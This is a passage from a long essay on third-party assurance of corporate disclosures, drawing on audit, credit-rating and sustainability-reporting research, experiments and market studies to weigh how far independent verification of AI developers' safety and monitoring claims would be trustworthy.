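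Much of this also applies to licensed AI verifiers. In both cases the client chooses and pays the checker, and the checker has official approval. Legal protection would also give a developer a reason to want a certificate even if it gave readers no information. Losses can again fall on people who had no part in the deal. Scholl points out that someone buying a building usually wants strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. Buyers of AI, by contrast, bear only part of the risk, so some may prefer a developer with a lenient verifier because that developer can concentrate on the features they want.

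The analogy is weaker in other respects. A credit rating is a forecast, whereas the claim that every agent session produced a log is about the past, and a leaked record could quickly prove the auditor wrong. A conclusion on a risk report is more like a rating, because the report estimates the chance of events that may never have happened. Banks could also choose among several agencies, while a frontier developer may find only a few qualified auditors, which limits its ability to shop around. But an auditor with few possible clients has a strong incentive to keep each one. According to Scholl, the banks knew they were taking advantage of the ratings. An AI developer may not know how dangerous its model is, so a lax audit could mislead the developer as well as the public.

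Scholl's accounting examples are mixed. After the Enron scandal, clients abandoned its auditor, Arthur Andersen, showing that a ruined reputation can destroy an audit firm. But after the crypto exchange FTX failed, its accountants paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided putting other large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. Regulators might be just as reluctant to revoke an AI auditor's licence if there are only a few such auditors.

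### Tests for show

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal with these problems. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of AI evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both bills, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that AI companies may test their models as a performance, to reassure the public rather than to find problems.

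Bauer-Kahan also says that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This pressure would exist even if evaluators worked for free, because they need the developer's permission to see its models and records, and the developer could withdraw it after a harsh report. She was passing on what she had heard, so her account does not show how many evaluators have softened a finding.

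Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. He said this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

### Whether better payment and scope would be enough

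Defenders of assurance reply that these faults lie in how companies buy it and can be fixed. Many critics agree. Boiral and colleagues observe that most critical studies of sustainability assurance don't directly question the importance of third-party checks, and that some are optimistic that the checks will become more rigorous.

The proposed fixes mostly aim to make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay AI evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged developers in a signed letter to use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their findings and disclose conflicts of interest. The signatories also want developers to let in several evaluation groups and give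 each the same access as the developers' own safety staff. One group could then publish a harsh finding without being the only outsider to have seen the problem.

Another fix is to assign auditors at random, which prevents a company from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods. This objection applies to Fathom's proposal, which relies on competition, but not to assurance in general. A public body could pay for better methods directly. Economists have also run experiments on who pays the auditor.

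Paying auditors from a pool and assigning them at random would not solve the problem of scope. An independent auditor with a secure income can still spend months checking a claim that leaves out the dangerous cluster. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which claims need checking and what counts as meeting them. Companies also may not adopt these repairs by choice, because a company that benefits from a weak check has little reason to pay for a stronger one. Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria question the common assumption that assurance improves over time, and their complaints about reports in 2020 closely resemble those of O'Dwyer and Owen in 2005.

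Evidence could refute either version of the sceptical case. The business version would be wrong if assurance changed readers' decisions, for example by leading them to lend at lower rates or choose another supplier. Comparing companies with and without assurance isn't enough to show this, because the companies that buy it may already have been better run. Any difference could then be a selection effect, meaning it would have appeared without the assurance.

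The critical version claims that the check is weak and that readers trust it more than they should. It would be wrong if the auditor's work made assured statements much more accurate, or if readers already gave weak checks little credit and strong ones more. An experiment in which people believed assured statements more than unassured ones would count against the business version but not the critical version, because misled readers would also believe them more.

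## Whether readers believe assured reports more

In the business version of the sceptical case, readers ignore assurance, so they would trust a report equally with and without it. Researchers usually test this by writing a report for an invented company, attaching an auditor's conclusion to some copies, and asking readers how much they trust the report. They assign the copies at random, so a difference in trust should not be a selection effect.

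Early experiments found that assurance raised trust. *Assurance of sustainability reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) found that readers rated environmental and social information as more reliable when it was assured. *Impact of assurance and assurer's professional affiliation on financial analysts' assessment* (Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett, 2011) found a similar result among financial analysts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

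In a more recent experiment, Quick and Yalçin (2025, *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*) asked financial analysts in Turkey to read about a construction group and its efforts to prevent bribery. On a scale from 1 to 7, analysts rated their trust in the bribery report at about 5.0 if it had been assured, compared with 3.5 if it had not. The difference is about as large as the typical spread between individual analysts' answers. Assurance also made the analysts more likely to recommend the company's shares and to buy them with their own money, but it didn't change how they judged the company's credit risk.

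These figures come from only 116 of the 237 analysts who took part. Quick and Yalçin excluded 84 who gave the wrong answer when asked whether the bribery report had any assurance, and another 37 who misidentified the provider. When they included everyone, the effect on trust was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), but the effect on share recommendations was.

### Readers who assume that someone has checked

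Many readers seem to assume that a published report has been checked. In *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, an American experiment, Sheldon and Jenkins (2020) recruited people online to read a drinks company's greenhouse gas figures. Of the 67 who read the figures without any assurance, 62 said afterwards that the figures had been verified to some degree, and 52 thought the verification was at least moderate. The researchers asked about "the extent" of verification, which may have encouraged a few readers to say yes.

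Sheldon and Jenkins found no overall effect of assurance on how believable a report seemed to the 153 people whose answers they used. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was about 1.8 whether the report had no, limited or reasonable assurance.

The two experiments compared different readers, which probably explains why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one. After the exclusions, Quick and Yalçin compared analysts who had noticed that their report was unchecked with analysts who had noticed that theirs was checked. Sheldon and Jenkins kept readers who had wrongly assumed that an unchecked report had been checked. Assurance probably adds a lot of trust for people who know that a report might be unchecked, and little for those who never considered it.

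That weakens the signalling argument. In the worked example, buyers paid nothing for an unchecked claim because they could see that the company had avoided the auditor. If most buyers don't notice this, a dishonest company can save the fee and still sell at nearly the same price as an honest one.

### Good news and bad news

Sheldon and Jenkins also varied the company's results, reporting emissions about 60% below the industry average in half of the copies and about 60% above it in the other half. Without assurance, readers believed the bad news more than the good news (2.1 against 1.4), presumably because a company has little reason to invent bad results. Limited assurance raised belief in the good news to 2.1, which closed the gap. Assurance had no clear effect on belief in the bad news.

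Oddly, reasonable assurance, the deeper check, raised belief in the good news only to 1.6, not significantly above the score with no assurance. Sheldon and Jenkins suggest that wording may be responsible, because only the limited-assurance report mentioned the other level of assurance. But only 18 people read the good news with reasonable assurance, so chance could also explain the result.

Assurance made the heavy emitter look like a better investment, even though the auditor had only confirmed its poor figures. Its average rating was −1.4 without assurance, −0.3 with limited assurance and −0.6 with reasonable assurance. Readers did not believe the assured report any more than the unassured one. They may have been rewarding the company for its honesty, or taken the auditor's presence as a sign of good management. An AI developer could benefit in the same way from an audit confirming that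 its monitoring has gaps.

### When the level and the auditor's name matter

Hodge and colleagues found that neither the level of assurance nor the type of auditor mattered on average, but the combination did. Readers had more confidence in a report checked by a top-tier accounting firm than in one checked by a specialist consultant, but only when the assurance was reasonable rather than limited. In the three-country experiment, Pflugrath and colleagues found that American analysts gave accountants more credit than consultants, while Australian and British analysts made little distinction between them.

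Several later experiments found that readers do respond to the level of assurance. Quick and Inwinkl (2020) tested bank directors in *Assurance on CSR reports*. According to Quick and Yalçin's summary, reasonable assurance had a stronger effect on the directors' willingness to lend than limited assurance did.

*Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) describes the most recent experiment, in which 87 business students in Egypt judged a renewable energy company. Each student saw the company's report first with limited assurance and then with reasonable assurance, either from an audit firm or from another kind of provider. The analysis covers only the 48 students who correctly identified the level of assurance. When an audit firm provided the assurance, their average willingness to rely on the information rose from 6.0 out of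 10 with limited assurance to 7.6 with reasonable assurance. The type of provider made no significant difference at either level, and students reacted better to reasonable assurance from a non-audit firm than to limited assurance from an audit firm.

The design probably exaggerates how much the level of assurance matters. Every student had just read an explanation of the two levels and saw limited assurance first, so anyone who thought the second version was supposed to be better could have scored it higher for that reason. The comparison between providers is also weak, because groups of 25 and 23 students are too small to reveal anything but a large difference.

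Quick and Yalçin compared assurance from the construction group's existing auditor with assurance from another audit firm. The level of assurance mattered only when the other firm provided it, with trust averaging 4.3 for limited assurance and 5.6 for reasonable assurance. For the existing auditor, trust was between 5.1 and 5.2 at both levels. Analysts rated the existing auditor as more competent, at 5.0 against 4.1, and about equally independent. Critics of the auditee-pays model would expect analysts to worry more about the independence of a firm that earns two fees from the same client.

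The effect of the assurer's identity varied across these experiments. A well-known accounting firm helped only with reasonable assurance in one, and the company's existing auditor helped only with limited assurance in another. The level of assurance had a more consistent effect, but mainly among readers who noticed it. When Quick and Yalçin included the analysts who had failed the study's checks, the overall effect of the level disappeared.

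A low level of assurance can hurt a company. Sheldon and Jenkins cite an experiment by Rivière-Giordano and co-authors in which financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company whose environmental disclosures had a low level of assurance than one whose disclosures had none. The analysts may have wondered why the company had not bought a higher level. If so, they were treating its choice of assurance as a signal, much as economists expect.

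### The expectation gap

Researchers measure the expectation gap by asking readers and auditors the same question about the same report. If readers are more confident than auditors, who know what the work involves, they probably think the auditor did more than it did. Accountants have recognised this problem in financial audits since the 1970s, and studies have usually found that investors are more confident than auditors think they should be.

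In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) made what they believe is the first such comparison for sustainability reports, and the first for limited assurance of any kind. They recruited 110 auditors from large accounting firms, who had nearly nine years of experience on average, and 117 MBA students to act as ordinary investors. Everyone read about an electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water. Its report showed that it had beaten its target for the year, and an auditor had given either limited or reasonable assurance.

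The limited-assurance report stated that the work was much narrower than the deeper check and did not lead to an opinion. Participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, so they could not have missed it. All participants then rated, from 1 to 11, their confidence that the water information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. Bhaskar and colleagues averaged the three answers.

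| Average confidence (1 to 11) | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| Students minus auditors | 0.69 | −0.14 | |

The students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but they lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly. It made no difference whether the company's reporting standard was written for investors or for a wider public.

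A gap of 0.69 is modest, about a third of the typical spread between individual answers. The evidence that the gap depends on the level is also fairly weak. Bhaskar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042, but they used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

The published averages for each question show that, with limited assurance, the students were about 0.9 points more confident than the auditors that the information was accurate and fairly stated, but only about 0.2 points more confident that it was complete. They seem to have realised that an auditor might miss what a company leaves out. That is encouraging for claims such as "our monitoring covers all internal use", where the main danger is an omission.

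The students also rated the company's managers as slightly more credible when the managers had chosen reasonable assurance, although this difference could be due to chance. The auditors did not, possibly because limited assurance is so common that they read nothing into the choice.

### Why the gap is trust without warrant

The earlier worked example can show what is wrong with a gap of this kind. In that example, the check caught half of the false claims, and 80 of the 100 companies passed. Of those 80, 60 were honest, so a reader who understands the check should be 75% confident in a claim that passed.

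If readers know that the check is light but think it catches three-quarters of false claims, they expect only 70 companies to pass and are 86% confident in each company that does. That is 26 percentage points above the original 60%. The auditor's work justifies 15 of those points, and the other 11 come from readers overestimating how many false claims the check catches. The 20 dishonest companies that passed benefit from this mistake as much as the honest ones. The mistake is a milder form of the one in the critics' case, where readers took a pass as proof.

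Readers could correct the mistake without trusting assurance less in general, because they would still have good reason to believe a checked claim more than an unchecked one. Ceres, a sustainability non-profit that works with investors, is more pessimistic. Bhaskar and colleagues quote its warning that limited assurance is of little value to investors and may give them "a false sense of comfort".

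The experiment can't show how much of the students' confidence was unwarranted, because the electronics company was fictitious and there was no true water figure to compare answers with. Bhaskar and colleagues use the auditors' answers as a benchmark but don't claim they are correct. Auditors may be too cautious about limited assurance, perhaps because they think about being sued. They may also be too confident in reasonable assurance. Students who agreed with them would then be overconfident too, and the experiment would show no gap.

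### What investors say in surveys

Assurance gets more support from investors in surveys than from participants in experiments. In a 2022 survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by Bhaskar and colleagues, 75% of investors said that assurance at the level used for financial statements would do the most to increase their confidence in sustainability reporting. Mortimore, Shaikh and Shamil (2026), in *Investors Views on Sustainability Assurance and Its Impact on Investment Decisions*, surveyed professional investors at large firms in developed countries. Most said they considered independent assurance when making investment decisions, and they named greater trust and credibility among its benefits.

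PwC sells assurance, and so does Bureau Veritas, the inspection and certification company where Mortimore works. But the results would be unsurprising from any source, because investors have little reason to say in a survey that they don't want reports checked, especially when the question doesn't mention the cost.

The experiments partly support these investors. Readers who notice reasonable assurance generally trust it more than limited assurance, but there is less evidence that it changes their decisions. In the Turkish study, the level of assurance affected analysts' trust in the bribery report but not their willingness to recommend or buy the shares. In the Egyptian study, students relied more on information with reasonable assurance from a non-audit firm than on information with limited assurance from an audit firm. They also valued the company more highly, but were not significantly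 more likely to invest.

Surveys may mislead most about attention, because someone who says that assurance matters to them may still not notice whether a particular report has any. More than a third of the Turkish analysts got this wrong minutes after reading the report, and 45% of the Egyptian students misidentified the level of assurance. The survey respondents were professional investors, who may read more carefully. Market prices are a better guide to whether they act on what they read.

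### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Participants in most of these experiments had to look at something that many readers would skip. Quick and Yalçin list six other experiments that lost 34% to 58% of their participants to failed checks, so their own losses were not unusual. Excluding inattentive people makes sense for measuring how readers react to assurance they have noticed, but it overestimates what a company gets for its fee, because many readers will miss the assurance conclusion.

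The exclusions can also undo some of the benefit of randomly assigning copies. Of the 52 Turkish analysts whose copy had no assurance, 29 failed a check. The 23 who remained may have been unusually careful or sceptical, and would have given low scores to any company's report. If so, part of the 1.5-point difference could come from who was left in the sample.

Participants in these experiments did not lose money if they trusted the wrong company. With something at stake, people might read more carefully, which would strengthen the effect of assurance and might also narrow the expectation gap. Students are reasonable stand-ins for individuals who buy a few shares, but not for pension funds. The Turkish experiment is valuable because its participants were working analysts, and even they often failed to notice the assurance.

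These experiments covered subjects such as water use, greenhouse gases and bribery. None used an AI developer's own safety report, so applying the results to AI requires some guesswork. The expectation gap may well be wider for AI safety reports, because few readers know what an auditor of a risk report would do. Bhaskar and colleagues note that investors are especially prone to overconfidence about unfamiliar disclosures and that gaps have narrowed as investors learned more. Readers may also assume that someone checked a report when no one did, particularly if a system card mentions outside testers who examined the model but not the document.

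Clearer wording could help readers understand the level of assurance. Sheldon and Jenkins describe work by Low and Boo, who found that less informed readers understood the level better when each kind of assurance report mentioned the other kind. The AI Assurance Levels partly do this, since the label AAL-1 implies that there is an AAL-2. But a reader seeing the label for the first time might think that level 1 is the best.

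An experiment could test these guesses. Researchers could take several developers' claims about monitoring, some true and some false, and have an auditor actually check some of them at one of the two levels. They would then show readers all the claims and let them skip the auditor's conclusions, as they can in ordinary life. Readers' answers about the false claims would show whether any added trust was warranted.

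## Whether investors reward assured companies

Unlike the participants in those experiments, shareholders and lenders have money at stake, so the prices they set are a harder test of whether assurance matters to them. Most researchers look at the cost of equity capital, the yearly return shareholders require for the risk of holding a company's shares. If assurance makes a company's statements easier to believe, shareholders should see less risk and accept a lower return. They would then pay more for the shares, and the company could raise money more cheaply.

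Researchers can't directly observe the return that shareholders require, so they often estimate it by calculating the return that would make a company's share price consistent with analysts' profit forecasts. The estimate therefore depends on those forecasts. If analysts correct an over-optimistic forecast and the share price stays the same, the estimate falls even though shareholders require the same return as before.

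### Cheaper capital for companies with assured reports

In *Save money by having your sustainability report assured* (Journal of Accountancy, 2018), Ryan Casey and Jonathan Grenier update their 2015 study of American companies. They used 4,164 sustainability reports from 1993 to 2014, of which 8.7% had assurance. The cost of capital fell by 0.7% at companies that obtained assurance and hardly changed at the others. The number of analysts following the assured companies rose by 5.8%, while the number following the others fell by 1.1%. After a company's first assurance, errors in analysts' profit forecasts shrank by 12.3% if an accounting firm had provided it and by 9.6% if another provider had.

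An invented company can show what the 0.7% fall might be worth. Its shares are worth $2 billion, and its shareholders require a return of 10% a year, or $200 million. The article doesn't make clear whether the fall is 0.7 percentage points or 0.7% of the original rate. In the first case, shareholders would accept 9.3%, which is $14 million a year less. In the second, they would accept 9.93%, which is $1.4 million a year less. A partner at one of the four largest accounting firms told Casey and Grenier that sustainability assurance costs between 5% and 10% of a company's financial audit fee. If the company's audit fee were $4 million, assurance would cost $200,000 to $400,000, so even the smaller saving would be several times the cost.

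A company that issues no new shares gets that saving as a higher share price, not as cash. The higher price benefits its shareholders but doesn't cover the auditor's fee. If the invented company sold $100 million of new shares, it would save $700,000 a year on that money under the first reading but only $70,000 under the second, which is less than the fee.

Casey and Grenier compared the estimated saving from a lower cost of capital with the assurance fee for 74 companies that obtained assurance for the first time. The saving exceeded the fee at 52 of them if the fee was 5% of the audit fee, and at 41 if it was 10%. But the cost of capital changes for many reasons, and some of these companies would have seen a large enough fall without assurance. If half of them would have, the saving would appear to exceed the fee at about 37 companies even if assurance had no effect, which is well below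 52 but close to 41. The comparison also leaves out the time a company's own staff spend on the work.

A larger international study had similar results. *Voluntary carbon assurance and the cost of equity capital* (2025) covers 44 countries from 2010 to 2017, with 6,500 observations, each of one company in one year. Companies with assured carbon figures had a lower cost of equity. The difference was bigger among companies with a poor record of cutting emissions, which fits Sheldon and Jenkins's finding that a heavy emitter looked like a better investment once an auditor had confirmed its figures.

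The difference was also bigger among companies outside emissions trading schemes. Companies inside such schemes generally have to get their emissions verified anyway, so voluntary assurance adds little. The pattern is therefore consistent with investors valuing the checking itself, and it would be harder to explain if assured companies were simply better run.

Not every study finds that investors reward assurance. *CSR report assurance in the USA* reports that assurance was not associated with a higher market value among large American companies. The study covers only one year, so it does not show what happened to companies after they hired an auditor.

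### Why the buyers of assurance are different

Even if assured companies always had cheaper capital, this could be a selection effect. For example, capable managers might both hire auditors and run companies that investors consider safe. Selection can also bias the comparison the other way. If companies hire auditors to win over distrustful investors, assured companies can have a higher cost of capital than others even if every audit lowers it.

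Companies known for strong sustainability performance and companies with a poor record both seem to buy assurance. Casey and Grenier found that both were more likely to buy it, and that buyers tended to be large, to have substantial international operations and to advertise heavily. Earlier data on 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004 also supported the idea that companies buy assurance when they need credibility.

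Casey and Grenier advise accounting firms to approach companies whose cost of capital seems unnecessarily high. If these are the companies that buy assurance, their cost of capital would probably fall afterwards even if the assurance had no effect, because unusually high values tend to move back towards normal. In a before-and-after comparison, that fall would look like an effect of the assurance.

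Ideally, researchers would assign auditors to companies at random, as the experimenters assigned reports to readers. Since companies decide for themselves whether to hire an auditor, researchers have to use weaker designs. Comparing different companies in the same year, as the study that found no reward did, is the most exposed to selection, because researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry but not for how good its managers are. Following the same company over time removes the effect of anything permanent about it, including good managers who were there throughout. It doesn't remove the effect of other changes that happened when the auditor was hired, such as a new finance director who hired the auditor and also cut the company's debts.

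An outside push can help researchers isolate an effect if it makes companies act for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. *Voluntary ESG Disclosure and Heterogeneous Beliefs among ESG Investors* (Kimbrough, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a push to study funds that choose shares on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. It compares each fund's holding of a share with that share's weight in the fund's benchmark index. If some funds held far more than the benchmark and others far less, their managers evidently disagreed about the company. Earlier research links such disagreement to a higher cost of capital.

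Funds disagreed less about companies that published ESG reports. To test whether the reports were the cause, Kimbrough and colleagues used a 2018 letter to chief executives in which BlackRock, the investment company, pressed the companies it held to publish them. Disagreement fell about companies that started reporting in apparent response. Reports also had a stronger effect when an accounting firm had assured them, but the study had no comparable event to test whether the assurance was the cause. That finding compares companies that chose such a firm with companies that did not.

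The same doubt applies to most claims about which kind of auditor investors prefer. Casey and Grenier found larger gains when the auditor was an accounting firm. *Do Carbon Assurance Providers Play a Strategic Role* (Datt, Segara and Yang, 2025) found that low emissions were associated with a lower cost of equity, and more strongly when an accountant rather than a specialist consultant had assured the figures. But Casey and Grenier also found that companies with poor sustainability records tended to choose other providers, so accountants may start with better clients. *Determinants of the selection of sustainability assurance providers* (Velte, 2025) reviewed 52 quantitative studies and concluded that the results were too few or too mixed to show clear effects of the choice of provider on a company's value. A company therefore has little reason to expect a better share price from one type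 of auditor than from another.

### When companies follow their rivals

The signalling argument depends on companies buying assurance because their claims are true. *What Explains the Rise of ESG Assurance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarises a study by Brandon Gipper, Samantha Ross and Shawn Shi of over 4,000 reports by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The share of companies in the index that had a report with some assurance rose from 16% in 2010 to 46% in 2020, while the share that published any report doubled from 38% to 76%. Among companies with a report, assurance therefore rose less, from about 42% to 61%.

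Companies bought assurance mainly because they had adopted a reporting framework and because their peers had assurance. The company characteristics that earlier researchers had emphasised played only a minor role. According to Quality Digest (2024), companies were more likely to hire an auditor when others in their sector did.

Reporting frameworks, such as the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative, set out what to measure and how, which gives auditors criteria to work with. A company that has adopted one can therefore buy assurance more easily, whether or not it needs to convince investors of anything. Shi suggests that hiring a competent auditor also strengthens the signal a company sends by adopting the framework. Both can be reasons to hire an auditor, but if only the first applies, investors learn much less from the hiring.

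Peer influence is a bigger problem for the signalling argument. If a chemicals company hires an auditor because three other chemicals companies did, the decision reveals little about its own emissions. Casey and Grenier saw something similar in their earlier data, and told accounting firms that they would probably gain little from selling assurance as a way for companies to stand out from competitors.

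Yet signalling could eventually produce the same pattern, if companies without an auditor began to look suspicious and hired one. In that case, companies that bought assurance early should have gained the most and later buyers little, while companies that held out should have faced a growing penalty. Casey and Grenier's estimates come from a period when fewer than one report in ten had assurance, so they are a poor guide to what assurance is worth now that most large American companies have at least some.

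The peer effect reduces the selection problem for researchers, since a company that hires an auditor to copy its rivals is less likely to be responding to its own good or bad fortune. Some of the problem remains because companies in the same sector tend to go through the same booms and scandals.

### Loans to private companies

Financial audits of private companies offer a cleaner comparison. The criteria are well established and an audit gives reasonable assurance, so audits vary much less than sustainability engagements do. Most private companies in the United States can choose whether to have an audit. The main outside readers of their financial statements are lenders, who can lose money if they believe a false figure.

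Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, studied 12,802 of these companies between 2001 and 2007. About a quarter of the annual accounts in his data were audited. To deal with selection, he used the share of companies with audits in each state, which should affect how likely a company is to have an audit but have no other connection with its interest rate. States differ in how they license accountants and tax businesses, so two similar companies in different states might make different choices about getting an audit.

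Minnis estimated that an audit lowered the interest rate by 0.64 percentage points. On the average company's debt of $3.6 million, that would save about $23,000 a year, compared with an audit cost of roughly $15,000 to $25,000. When he included only companies with a close match in size, the estimate fell to 0.42 points, which would save about $15,000 on the same debt, barely enough to cover the cheapest audit. But the companies without audits were already paying an accountant for a lighter service. A review, which gives limited assurance, can cost 30% to 60% as much as an audit, so the extra cost of an audit may be well below the full fee.

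Lenders also seemed to use the figures in audited accounts, rather than only rewarding companies for having an auditor. Interest rates followed a company's reported profits and assets more closely when its accounts were audited.

Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, gives the final estimate as 0.69 points but doubts that the method fully solves the selection problem. The share of companies with an audit ranged from 8.1% in one state to 38.5% in another, which seems too wide a range for licensing rules to explain. It may reflect differences in states' wealth or industries, which could affect interest rates directly. Minnis also had no data on the type of loan, whether the borrower offered collateral, or whether the owner had ever gone bankrupt. Cassar looked at companies in a 2003 Federal Reserve survey and found no significant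 link between audits and interest rates once he accounted for company size.

The interest rate may be misleading because Minnis had to calculate it by dividing a company's interest payments by its debt. Suppose a company reports $210,000 of interest on $3 million of debt, which is 7%. If an auditor finds another $300,000 of unrecorded debt, the calculated rate falls to 6.36%, even though no lender has changed its terms. That drop of 0.64 points is the same as Minnis's estimate. Finding unrecorded interest would raise the calculated rate, so the overall bias is uncertain.

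Korean data partly address the selection problem. Cassar reports that Kim, Simunic, Stein and Yi studied private companies in South Korea, including 840 that changed their audit status. Companies that began to have audits then paid significantly less for their debt. Good managers who were already there can't explain this change, though a company might start having audits just as it becomes a safer borrower.

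In *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026) studied 7,420 small private companies between 2006 and 2022, none of which had to have an audit. Companies that chose to have one paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher than those that didn't, and hiring one of the four largest accounting firms made no difference. Ichev and colleagues think the audited companies were riskier to begin with and used the audit to get loans at all.

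If so, the audit may have helped them even though they paid more. A company that can borrow only with an audit is better off having one, even at 8% interest. Comparing interest rates makes the audit look like a mistake because companies that were refused loans have no rate to compare. Selection could also distort the studies of sustainability reports. If it can make audited companies look 1.7 points worse, it could also account for the 0.7-point advantage of assured companies.

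Some investors may offer companies little reward for assurance because they can gather information themselves. Cassar points out that banks also use tax returns, credit scores and their years of experience with a borrower. An investor who puts a billion dollars into a frontier AI developer may likewise be able to ask for private information. Such an investor might offer little reward for a public assurance report, even if people with no access to the developer would benefit greatly from it.

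### When British companies could drop their audits

In most of these studies, it is hard to separate the effect of an audit from other differences between companies that choose one and companies that don't. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, asked whether credit raters learn something from that choice. They used a change in British law. All the small private companies in their sample had to have an audit in 2003, but could choose whether to have one in 2004.

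ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article that Lennox wrote for Singapore's institute of accountants, reports that 3,440 of the 5,139 companies kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it straight away. The companies that kept it were audited in both years, so the only change was that outsiders could now see that they wanted the audit. Their credit ratings improved, even after Lennox and Pittman adjusted for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. The companies that dropped the audit had their ratings cut, which reflects both the loss of checking and the fact that they had shown they didn't want it.

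This is the best evidence that choosing to be checked is itself a signal. The companies did not pick when the choice became available, which removes much of the doubt about timing. However, the agencies may grade companies partly against one another, in which case some of the upgrades may only reflect the downgrades of the companies that left. A better credit rating also does not necessarily mean a cheaper loan.

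### What a legal requirement takes away

If part of the reward comes from choosing to be audited, a law that requires every company to have an auditor will remove that part, but the value of the checking will remain. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies are careful and 40 are careless, and that an audit catches half of the careless ones. While audits are voluntary, 45 careful companies and 10 careless ones ask for one. Before any auditor starts work, lenders can infer that 82% of these companies are careful. The auditors then catch 5 of the careless ones, so 90% of the 50 companies that pass are careful.

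When the law requires every company to have an audit, 80 companies pass and only 75% of them are careful. A pass is therefore less informative than before, and the 45 careful companies that already had audits stand out less. But auditors now catch 20 careless companies instead of 5, and the 15 careful companies that had gone without an audit are no longer grouped with the 30 careless ones that avoided it.

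A lender choosing between borrowers may prefer the voluntary system because it sorts them better, while people whom a careless company could injure would probably prefer the compulsory one because it catches more careless companies. Lennox argues that companies left to themselves may buy too few audits, since outsiders benefit without contributing to the fee. He adds that this is a weak reason for compulsion if hardly any outsiders benefit, as with a small family business. The argument is much stronger when thousands of strangers depend on a safety claim.

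Auditors may also do less when their clients don't want an audit. In 2003, when every British company in the sample had to have an audit, those that would drop it a year later paid £4,270 on average, while those that would keep it paid £5,680. The difference remained after Lennox and Pittman adjusted for the size of the company and the audit firm. Lennox concludes that the reluctant companies had been keeping the cost to a minimum. Levels (2026), in *ESG Disclosure and Green Investment in the EU*, a review of 99 publications, similarly warns that compulsory reporting may lead weaker companies to fill their sustainability reports with standard phrases. Levels also warns that findings from voluntary disclosure may not carry over to compulsory regimes.

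A legislator shouldn't expect a compulsory audit to give every company the 0.64-point saving that Minnis estimated, because lenders may have been rewarding companies partly for choosing to be audited. But if the law required only limited assurance, a company could still stand out by choosing reasonable assurance, provided investors noticed the difference.

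## Whether assurance makes disclosures more accurate

Investors may reward a company for having an auditor even if its figures are no more accurate than its rivals'. Their trust is warranted only if assurance leads companies to publish fewer false statements. This is hard to test because, for most sustainability claims, nobody has the true figure to compare with the published one. Researchers have instead used a model's estimate of what a company should have emitted, satellite data, and companies' later corrections to their own reports. In one case in India, they sent engineers to repeat the measurements.

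### Reported and expected emissions

Brandon Gipper, Fiona Sequeira and Shawn Shi built a model that predicts a company's carbon emissions from its industry and how much it produces. They counted a report as more accurate the closer its emissions figure was to the prediction. *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention* (Gelfand, 2024) reports that assurance improved quality by 26% for emissions from sources a company controls, such as its vehicles, and by 34% for emissions from producing the energy it buys. The improvement was larger when the assurance was more thorough, and data from 42 other countries showed a similar effect.

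Suppose the model predicts five million tonnes for the cement maker that reported four million. If a 26% improvement means the gap between the two figures shrinks by 26%, assurance would raise the reported figure to about 4.26 million tonnes.

But a company can have a gap without having made an error. A cement maker with unusually clean kilns would look inaccurate even if it reported its emissions correctly, and an auditor would look effective if it pushed every client towards a typical figure. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi therefore also used two survey-based measures, and assurance was also associated with better carbon accounting on both.

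Two other findings make it less likely that the result is only a selection effect. Accuracy improved only for the type of emissions that the auditor had checked, whereas better management would probably have improved it for both types. The same companies' reports also became more accurate after France, Italy and Spain made assurance compulsory, and the law decided when that happened. This second finding is more encouraging for compulsory assurance than the British evidence that reluctant companies spent as little as they could on their audits.

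*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) compared listed companies between 2016 and 2021. Those with assurance reported a carbon intensity, or emissions relative to the size of the business, 9.5% higher than similar companies without it. This would be expected if companies without an auditor tend to leave emissions out. The assured companies' carbon intensity fell by 3.3% the following year. Companies with ambitious emissions targets showed no extra reduction once Berg and colleagues accounted for assurance.

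Heavy emitters may be more likely to hire auditors, as Casey and Grenier found of companies with poor sustainability records. But if the higher figures do come from better counting, ranking companies by reported emissions penalises the more honest ones. An AI developer that builds a full inventory of its agents could likewise be penalised for reporting more monitoring failures than a rival that never counted its agents.

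### Companies with something to hide

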